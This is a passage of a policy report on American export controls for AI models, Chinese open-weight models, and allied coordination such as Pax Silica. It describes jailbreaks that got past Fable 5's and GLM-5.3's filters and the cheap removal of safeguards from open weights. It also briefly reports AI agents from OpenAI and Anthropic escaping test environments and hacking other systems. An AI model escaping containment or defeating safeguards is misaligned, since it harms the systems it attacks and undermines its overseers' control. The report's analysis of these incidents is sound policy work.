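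The package gained support in the autumn after lawmakers from both parties questioned whether Nvidia's leadership had complied with export law (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included three chip measures. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote that week (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

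## Can American controls on AI models work when Chinese models are freely available?

The US government can order an American company to switch off a model on the company's servers, but it cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded. Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download. Controls on American models can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, perhaps by four to seven months based on recent evidence, but cannot stop it.

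### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had strict filters against requests that might help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that use its models to find and fix security flaws.

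Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of Fable 5's filters. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary about the findings. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees.

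Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day. Its other models stayed available.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about the Amazon technique, a "jailbreak", or way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, with this technique, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code.

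If those tests are right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and Rasser wrote in July that it was still unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claims.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models. It was available to the public again the next day.

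The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic lists four:

- Government testers get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic promptly tells officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
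- It provides staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It works with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The company says the commitments partly continue existing work, so it is hard to tell how much the order added.

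The order still gave Washington a power it had not formally claimed. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for developers to work with the government on new models. By the end of the month, Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted Lutnick as saying officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. At the government's request, another American developer had meanwhile limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners.

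### The letter and its legal basis

Export rules normally rely on published lists of goods, destinations and buyers. In an "is-informed" letter, the Commerce Department privately tells one company that certain transactions need a licence, even if the published rules do not require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, sometimes before issuing a public rule. A letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

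The law firm Mayer Brown says in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the letter relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

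It is doubtful whether either power covers what the department did. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. The AI Diffusion Rule had controlled model weights, but Mayer Brown thinks the department's action would be the first control on a model itself.

The letter also treated using Fable 5 over the internet as an export, although the department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act seem to have thought that the department still lacked the authority to control such remote use.

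The power over military intelligence was a poor fit too. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But the provision concerns particular countries, and the letter applied equally to Canadians and Russians. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

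An order of doubtful legality can still work for a few weeks, because breaking an export rule on purpose is a crime and few companies would take that risk while waiting for a judge. A permanent system would need a firmer legal basis, because developers would have time to challenge it. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models under published rules and has emergency powers it could use in proportion to the problem. He thinks the existing arrangement is more open to capture than an agency would be, since one company's unverified claim led to the shutdown of another company's product.

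Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models, so some observers suspected retaliation. Rasser does not rely on that theory, and the second letter and the quick withdrawal are at least consistent with a real security worry.

### Who bore the cost

The order worked within hours because Anthropic is an American company and controlled every running copy of the models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe this as closing a chokepoint, in Farrell and Newman's sense. But a government usually closes a chokepoint to shut out an adversary while its own companies keep their access. Washington could not limit this order to adversaries, so everyone lost the models, including American customers.

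Anthropic said it was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. Customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy, which encouraged their governments to look for alternatives. Chinese developers lost at most the chance to copy Fable 5's answers for a few weeks.

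Better identity checks might let a developer exclude only foreigners next time. They would reduce the disruption to Americans but not completely solve the security problem, because a foreign user could get access through an American company or a stolen account.

The United States has weaker tools against Chinese models. It has put the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai) on the Entity List, but that does not stop anyone from downloading Zhipu's models. It could also ban American companies from using Chinese models and ban American cloud providers from running them. Neither ban would affect a copy in Brazil or on a criminal's server.

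### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its filters or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently gives up these options when it releases the model's weights, because people can copy the files and run the model where nobody can monitor its use. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse that training. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

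That model was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and attackers may not even need to alter it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic researchers tested simple ways of getting past the model's safeguards, these succeeded between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same methods failed against Anthropic's own models. Zhipu accepts that it cannot control how people change or use the model once the weights are public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

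Downloading a large model is easier than running one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the model needs 2,800 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80, so holding the model takes

2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 chips,

which would cost about $875,000 at the price CSIS used. Compressing the parameters reduces that number, while serving many users at once increases it. A criminal could rent the chips for a few hours at a small fraction of the price. Thirty-five chips are also far below the 760 or so at which the November rule requires a licence for data centres serving Chinese companies. Chip controls can limit how many copies of an open model a Chinese company runs, but they do little to stop a small group from running one.

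Open weights also have benefits, including for security. A hospital or a government can run an open model without sending data to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. In July, OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that the company used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach after the safeguards on American models stopped them from helping.

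Woodward and Rogoyski compare open models with encryption. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, but the methods spread through academic publications and free software. The government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. AI models are just as easy to copy but harder to create. Many programmers could write an encryption program from a published description, while only a few companies can train a model near the frontier. If all of those companies kept their weights private, controls on access could work much better than the encryption rules did, but American law can require this only of the American companies.

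### How far behind the open models are

The British AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot published the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it did significantly worse than the leading American models but better than any earlier open model.

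One test measured how far a model could get in turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2 and an American average of 76 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The other test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the top American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it six and seven times.

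The institutes called the results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall score came from a single set of tasks, and the simulated network had no defenders. To measure the American models' full ability, the institutes switched off some of their safeguards. They did not have to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards never prevented it from attempting an attack. A criminal choosing between the public versions might therefore find the weaker Chinese model more useful. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reports, so anyone with the hardware can now run it.

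Two later estimates concern GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues found it strong at building complete attacks by itself, five months after Anthropic announced that ability in Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, combined the results of many hacking tests and found a slightly longer gap. The table compares these estimates with the institutes' results for GLM-5.2, which include a separate assessment by CAISI (2026), and with AISI's test of Moonshot's October model.

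| Source | Chinese model | Comparable American level | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 5 |
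| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models at the time | 6–7 |
| AISI, later test | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 |

AISI measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. About four months after Washington's June directive restricted Mythos 5, a Chinese company had a model that performed about as well on hacking exercises (last row).

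All of this evidence concerns hacking, and AISI warns against using it to draw conclusions about other abilities. The gap could be longer or shorter for biology, where open models could also be dangerous.

### How widely Americans use Chinese models

OpenRouter, a platform that sends developers' requests to different models, publishes the most quoted usage figures. Minevich (2026), in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*, reports that Chinese models took the top five places on the platform in July 2026 and handled more than 60 percent of its traffic. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites estimates that Chinese models processed 60 to 63 percent of the text of American companies using the platform, up from less than 10 percent a year earlier.

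OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to compare models and switch between them, which makes them unusually sensitive to price. The figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy from Anthropic or OpenAI under contract. They also leave out companies that run Chinese models on their own machines, so they may miss a good deal of the use of Chinese models.

The platform counts tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a cheap model can process a great many tokens for little money. AISI estimated that the same amount of text cost $85 with two of Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Suppose Chinese models have 60 percent of the tokens and every American token costs what the Opus models charge. If the Chinese models all cost as much as GLM-5.2, their share of spending would be

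(0.6 × 46) ÷ (0.6 × 46 + 0.4 × 85) ≈ 45 percent.

If they were all as cheap as DeepSeek V4-Pro, it would be about 2 percent. Models can therefore process most of the tokens while receiving a small share of the money, and presumably while doing a small share of the most demanding work.

Evidence from individual companies avoids some of these problems. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the figures. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese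 models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It thought it could take six months to replace one of them, which was part of a larger system.

The usual controls would be hard to apply to these companies' use of Chinese models because there is no shipment for customs officers to stop and no payment for a bank to block. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no contract with a Chinese developer and had paid nothing to one. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States. Investigators chose the three companies, so their cases cannot show how common such use is.

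The chairmen compare the models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They argue that models will be harder to trace, because a company can adapt one, rename it and put it inside another product. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that removing them would take years. DoorDash's six months suggests that one company could do it much faster, if it knew which of its products contained a Chinese model. The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This is more realistic than a general ban, because a government can inspect its own suppliers.

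They also want more American open-weight models, as do the supporters of a bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). American models would ease concerns about who trained a model and reduce dependence on Chinese developers, but Washington could not recall them either. They would also add to the risk of misuse unless developers hold back the most dangerous abilities.

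### Futile rules or useful delay?

Some critics argue that restricting American models does not slow the spread of dangerous abilities unless the government has a plan for comparable open models from rivals. SecureWorld's *Alert*, published while Fable 5 was still offline, reported that GLM-5.2 already performed in the same range as Mythos. It cited two of these critics, the security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who helped design American export controls.

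The claim about GLM-5.2 was premature, since AISI and CAISI both put it at the level of Opus 4.6, a weaker model than Mythos. But GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview by September, so the critics were only a few months early. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which gave Chinese developers little chance to copy its answers. This restriction did not stop Zhipu from coming close, though Zhipu may have learned from other American models.

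Those few months can still be valuable. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

How much the delay is worth depends on how fast defenders can repair what they find. Suppose they fix half of the remaining serious flaws every two months. After G months, the share still open is

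2^(−G/2),

or 25 percent after four months and 9 percent after seven. If each halving takes a year instead, 79 percent are still open after four months and 67 percent after seven. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI already finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them, in which case the slower rate may be nearer the truth. Many institutions also neglect to install repairs that exist. The House committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

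Preparation time is useful only if defenders have the restricted model. Project Glasswing gave them access, which the June directive then cut off. Anthropic's partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, more than a tenth of the four months before Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up, and many foreign partners waited longer. Critics of the directive have a strong case, but their criticism applies much less to a staged release, in which defenders get a model first and the public gets it once the worst flaws are fixed.

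A restriction on access also loses most of its security value once an equivalent open model exists. From then on it mainly inconveniences honest users, who might switch to the Chinese model. Officials would need to keep testing open models, as CAISI already does, and lift restrictions as those models catch up. For the Amazon technique, Anthropic's results imply that open models had already caught up before the government imposed the control.

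Many American rules can work even when Chinese models are freely available, because they don't govern who may use a model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that OpenAI's July accident happened during an internal test, so a rule on public release would not have prevented it. Requiring American laboratories to isolate such tests would make the laboratories safer even if every Chinese model were free.

The case for delay also assumes that the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed American models. That has been true of hacking so far, but the House committee warns that Washington can no longer count on a six-month lead in that area. If a Chinese developer reached such an ability first and published the weights, American defenders would get no head start. Beijing might prevent such a release for its own reasons. The committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign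 access to its most advanced models, which would leave Airbnb and DoorDash with the versions they already have.

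## Would other countries follow an American lead?

Allies have followed Washington on technology controls before, usually after long pressure, and China has sometimes retaliated against them for it. They have little to follow yet on AI safety, because Congress has passed no general law on it and the agreements Washington offers its partners contain no safety duties. The European Union already has stricter rules than the United States, and Britain wants to lead its own international agreement.

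### How rules cross borders

A rule can spread abroad without any foreign government agreeing to it. Companies that sell in many countries often find it cheaper to make one product that meets the strictest law than a different version for each market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, because so many companies follow European rules worldwide, such as those on chemicals and data protection.

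Governments also copy one another. In 2023 an American executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. South Korea's AI law later used the same threshold for imposing extra safety duties. The EU adopted the same kind of threshold but set it at 10²⁵, which covers more models. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, but other governments kept using such thresholds.

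A government can also press others to act by threatening penalties or by applying its own law to their companies, as the United States does with the foreign direct product rule. Or it can form a club whose members accept common rules in return for benefits outsiders do not get, such as chips or investment.

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe how companies and governments respond to each other. When a government regulates an activity at home, companies either comply or move the activity to a country with looser rules. The government can accept this or extend its law abroad. If many governments extend their laws, companies face conflicting duties, and some leave a market. *AI regulation* concludes that neither the United States nor the EU will impose its AI rules on the world, because other countries have too much at stake. It expects fragmentation with occasional bursts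 of cooperation.

The argument that other countries would not follow the US is strongest for rules that help decide who leads in AI, such as copyright law or limits on research. It is weaker for a duty to report accidents, which threatens other countries' interests much less and so could spread further.

### Could Washington have a Brussels effect?

Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The regulating state needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The people or companies it regulates must be unable to escape the rules by moving, and it must be hard to make different versions of the product for different markets.

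The United States easily meets the condition on market size for its own developers and for European ones with American customers. It has less leverage over Chinese developers of open-weight models. Airbnb and DoorDash pay nothing for the Chinese models they use, so a developer shut out of the American market would lose little revenue from companies like them.

The US government's ability to regulate AI is uneven. CAISI can test models for dangerous abilities, and the Commerce Department took a model offline within hours in June 2026. But no federal agency has clear legal power to require safety tests of every frontier model, and the bureau that runs export controls has long been understaffed.

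Strictness is the condition that the United States most clearly fails to meet today. A company that builds for the strictest law would start with the EU's. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act, while the EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the European maximum is €300 million. California's SB 27 or Amodei's waiting period would change the comparison, since EU law has no similar limit on how quickly a developer may use a new model for research.

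Whether developers could escape a rule by moving depends on the kind of rule. Bradford argues that consumers stay where they are, so a company that wants to sell to them has to follow their government's rules. A required test before release works this way. But a company could avoid a limit on research by doing the research in another country, and still sell to Americans. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and then offered the service in Europe as well.

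An AI developer would find such a move harder than Google did, since it would need thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and an American export licence. Congress could also apply a limit to American companies wherever they operate. The CLOUD Act of 2018 does something similar by making American companies hand over data under a warrant even if they store it abroad. A new company founded elsewhere would be harder for Congress to regulate, and some governments would welcome one. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, which brought it well-paid jobs while other EU countries bore part of the cost.

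The last condition also favours rules on testing. Training a frontier model is so expensive that developers normally train one and sell it everywhere. A test that New York or Washington required would therefore protect users in Brazil too. Filters and features are easier to vary between markets. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) gives the examples of Apple, which delayed live translation and other features in the EU, and Meta, which held back its Llama models there. Both companies continued to offer the same products elsewhere.

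A Brussels effect would carry American testing rules to foreign users of American models, but it would do little to change how a Chinese company trains a model that it gives away.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could have taken the business that American firms lost. Washington pressed both governments to act, and the three reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of equipment in March, and the Dutch government published its own rules at the end of June, both without naming China as the target.

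The two allies had security worries of their own, and both rely on American military protection. They also knew that Washington could claim authority over many of their machines. Adopting national controls let them make the licensing decisions themselves, and in December 2024 the United States exempted them from its extended rules. This is good evidence that allies will follow when the alternative is direct American control of their companies. It is weaker evidence for areas where Washington cannot impose such control.

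The commercial cost was slow to appear. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, as Chinese chipmakers bought the models they could still get. Some of those purchases probably replaced later ones. The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to support domestic toolmakers, so the Dutch and Japanese firms may bear most of the cost years later.

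China responded much faster. Within days of the Dutch rules, it introduced licence requirements for gallium and germanium exports to all countries, including those that had imposed no controls of their own. Japan faced more direct pressure. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan tightened its controls further, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals.

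Such pressure worked quickly on the Netherlands in the dispute over Nexperia, the Chinese-owned chipmaker covered by the American ownership rule. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over the company's decisions. It cited poor management, although court documents showed that American officials had earlier pressed for a new chief executive. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package most of its chips. The chips were cheap and simple, but European carmakers could not replace them in time and warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

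### The campaign against Huawei

From 2018 the United States urged its allies to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks, arguing that Beijing could use the equipment to spy or to shut networks down. The allies' responses ranged from a complete ban to no ban.

| Country | Response | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Banned Huawei from 5G in August 2018 | China restricted Australian barley, wine and coal in 2020, for several reasons |
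| Sweden | Banned Huawei from 5G in October 2020 | Ericsson's share of a major Chinese 5G contract fell from about 11 to 2 percent |
| Britain | Allowed a limited role in January 2020, then ordered removal by the end of 2027 | Up to £2 billion and a delay of two to three years, by the government's estimate |
| Germany | Agreed with operators in July 2024 to remove some equipment by 2026 and some software by 2029 | Less disruption, but years of further dependence |
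| United Arab Emirates | Kept Huawei equipment | Talks about buying American F-35 fighters stalled, partly over Huawei |

Australia's case is the hardest to interpret. China imposed the trade restrictions two years after the Huawei ban, and after Australia had called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. But the ban was among 14 grievances that the Chinese embassy gave to Australian journalists in 2020, so it was probably part of the reason for the restrictions. Sweden's loss is easier to trace, because China's state-owned operators could punish Ericsson by ordering less.

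Britain changed its mind about Huawei after Washington cut the company off from American chip technology in May 2020. British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for Huawei equipment built with substitute parts. Members of the governing party were also rebelling over Huawei, so the sanctions were not the only cause, but Washington's control over Huawei's suppliers helped change British policy after two years of warnings had failed to.

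The United States had no company that could supply a complete 5G network, so it was asking allies to pay Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung more than Huawei charged. In AI it has the best products, but price is still a problem. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, says China is repeating the Huawei strategy with its open models, supplying them and often the infrastructure beneath them free or at a much lower price.

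### Where governments stand

#### The European Union

The EU began applying its AI Act to general-purpose models in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

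Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If the Commission proceeds and wins, European law will govern some of the work inside American laboratories before any federal law does. The EU would then be leading, and American developers would have a reason to want a federal rule that matched the European one.

The EU has meanwhile moved closer to Washington on supplies, signing the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June 2026, less than two weeks after the Fable 5 shutdown. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty" and mentions it with new legislation to strengthen European chip supplies. So the EU joined an American group partly to become less dependent, which may not be what Washington intended.

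A binding agreement looks much further off. In an April briefing, the Atlantic Council, a pro-American think tank, called a grand transatlantic agreement on AI unfeasible, according to *Pax Silica* (Howell, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the initiative. The Council's reasons included unpredictable American policy on trade and China, and divisions over China within Europe and across the Atlantic. The EU signed the declaration two months later, but this does not contradict the briefing, because the declaration created no binding obligations.

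#### Britain

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that he presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on one principle, that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

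Britain calls the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Amodei's plan for an American law contains similar measures, so a government that accepted the compact would find such a law easy to accept too. But the compact has no agreed text yet, and the G20 works by consensus, which usually favours broad wording.

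Britain brings some expertise to the talks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) cites a warning from AISI, the British testing institute, that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems. Burnham told the committee that hackers who attacked the work and pensions ministry the previous week seemed to have used AI.

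#### Japan and South Korea

Japan's and South Korea's AI laws require less of companies than the EU's. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and relies mostly on voluntary cooperation, with no fines. South Korea's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers safety, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government also promised not to fine companies for at least a year. Either country could accept rules like New York's or California's without changing its general approach much.

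Both are also among the American partners with the most to lose if China cut off supplies. As TechRepublic's *G7 Critical Minerals Push Targets AI and Chip Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out, assembling electronics at home does not remove a country's exposure to minerals that China refines or licenses. China tightened its controls on exports to Japan in January 2026 in a dispute over Taiwan, which shows that Beijing will use such controls in disputes unrelated to technology.

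#### India and the Gulf states

India was initially outside Pax Silica but has since joined. It also signed a narrower declaration in November 2026, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. A 2026 Carnegie Endowment article notes that some American observers worry about India's growing dependence on Chinese technology, while India wants to develop its own AI. American products will therefore have to compete with Indian as well as Chinese ones, and the article advises Washington to avoid coercion.

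The United Arab Emirates and Qatar have also joined Pax Silica. Bahrain signed the group's June statement on AI without being a member, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. The Gulf states have the money and energy for large data centres but need American licences for the best chips, which gives Washington more leverage over them than over most of its partners.

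They are still keeping other options open. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that his country sought "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". He said it was too early to tell what the restrictions on Anthropic's models would mean for the spread of American technology.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Netherlands attended the first summit but did not sign, even though ASML makes it one of the most important countries in the supply chain.

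*Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, which is one more, probably because it includes Taiwan. Critics quoted by Bean call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still thinks it is the best group available.

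Members say they will encourage joint investment, reduce risky dependencies, respond to unfair trade practices and protect sensitive technology. They also say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration sets no targets or deadlines, and no penalty for a member that does nothing.

The wording of the *Pax Silica Declaration* has also become milder. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* gives the December 2025 text, and a Lithuanian government website has a later version.

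| Subject | December 2025 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on others | "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
| Unfair competition | "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Technology controls | "coordinating the enforcement" of members' policies | "cooperation on the enforcement" of members' policies |
| Networks and data centres | Only trusted ones, free from control by countries of concern | Trusted ones, with no mention of countries of concern |

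Neither version names China, but the earlier one comes closer. The later one also drops a reference to President Trump. These changes make the declaration easier for a government that fears Chinese retaliation to sign, and they commit it to less.

#### Does it include AI safety?

The declaration calls "trustworthy systems" essential to security and prosperity, but it imposes no AI safety duties. Members don't have to test models, report accidents or slow anything down.

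The group's other main text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, leans the opposite way. The 35 countries and regions that signed it at the June 2026 summit support a "pro-growth regulatory environment" that helps companies test, deploy and expand AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. That goes a little further than the text, which also refers to "secure and trusted" AI and would not prevent a member from requiring safety tests. But if Washington later asked its partners to adopt strict rules, they could point out that it had asked them to sign a statement favouring light ones.

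Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, says no existing group was built "to manage the AI economy", according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). He offers Pax Silica as an alternative to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, which he thinks would lead countries to duplicate each other's investments by emphasizing digital sovereignty.

The United States does not always resist safety language. The *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), which ministers from the United States and six other large democracies agreed in Paris in May, includes commitments on AI safety. However, the G7 has far fewer members than Pax Silica and does not control chip exports as a group.

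#### Money and the San Francisco Declaration

Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which concerns protecting AI technology and infrastructure. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The EU did not sign. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the declaration's stated aims include stopping the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

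The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. If a later American government wanted common safety rules, the last group would be an obvious place to discuss them.

American funding is uncertain. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but the newspaper could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. The full sum would be about 2 percent of the $12 billion planned for Project Vault, the American minerals reserve. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, which could help customs officers find smuggled chips. The newspaper could not confirm that anyone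 had received the money.

A member can also face opposition at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes protests by tens of thousands of people in the Philippines against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Chinese state media have attacked the group too, with Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calling the ten signatories "an exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. So far this is criticism rather than retaliation, perhaps because the members have agreed to so little that would hurt China.

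### What a follower gains and risks

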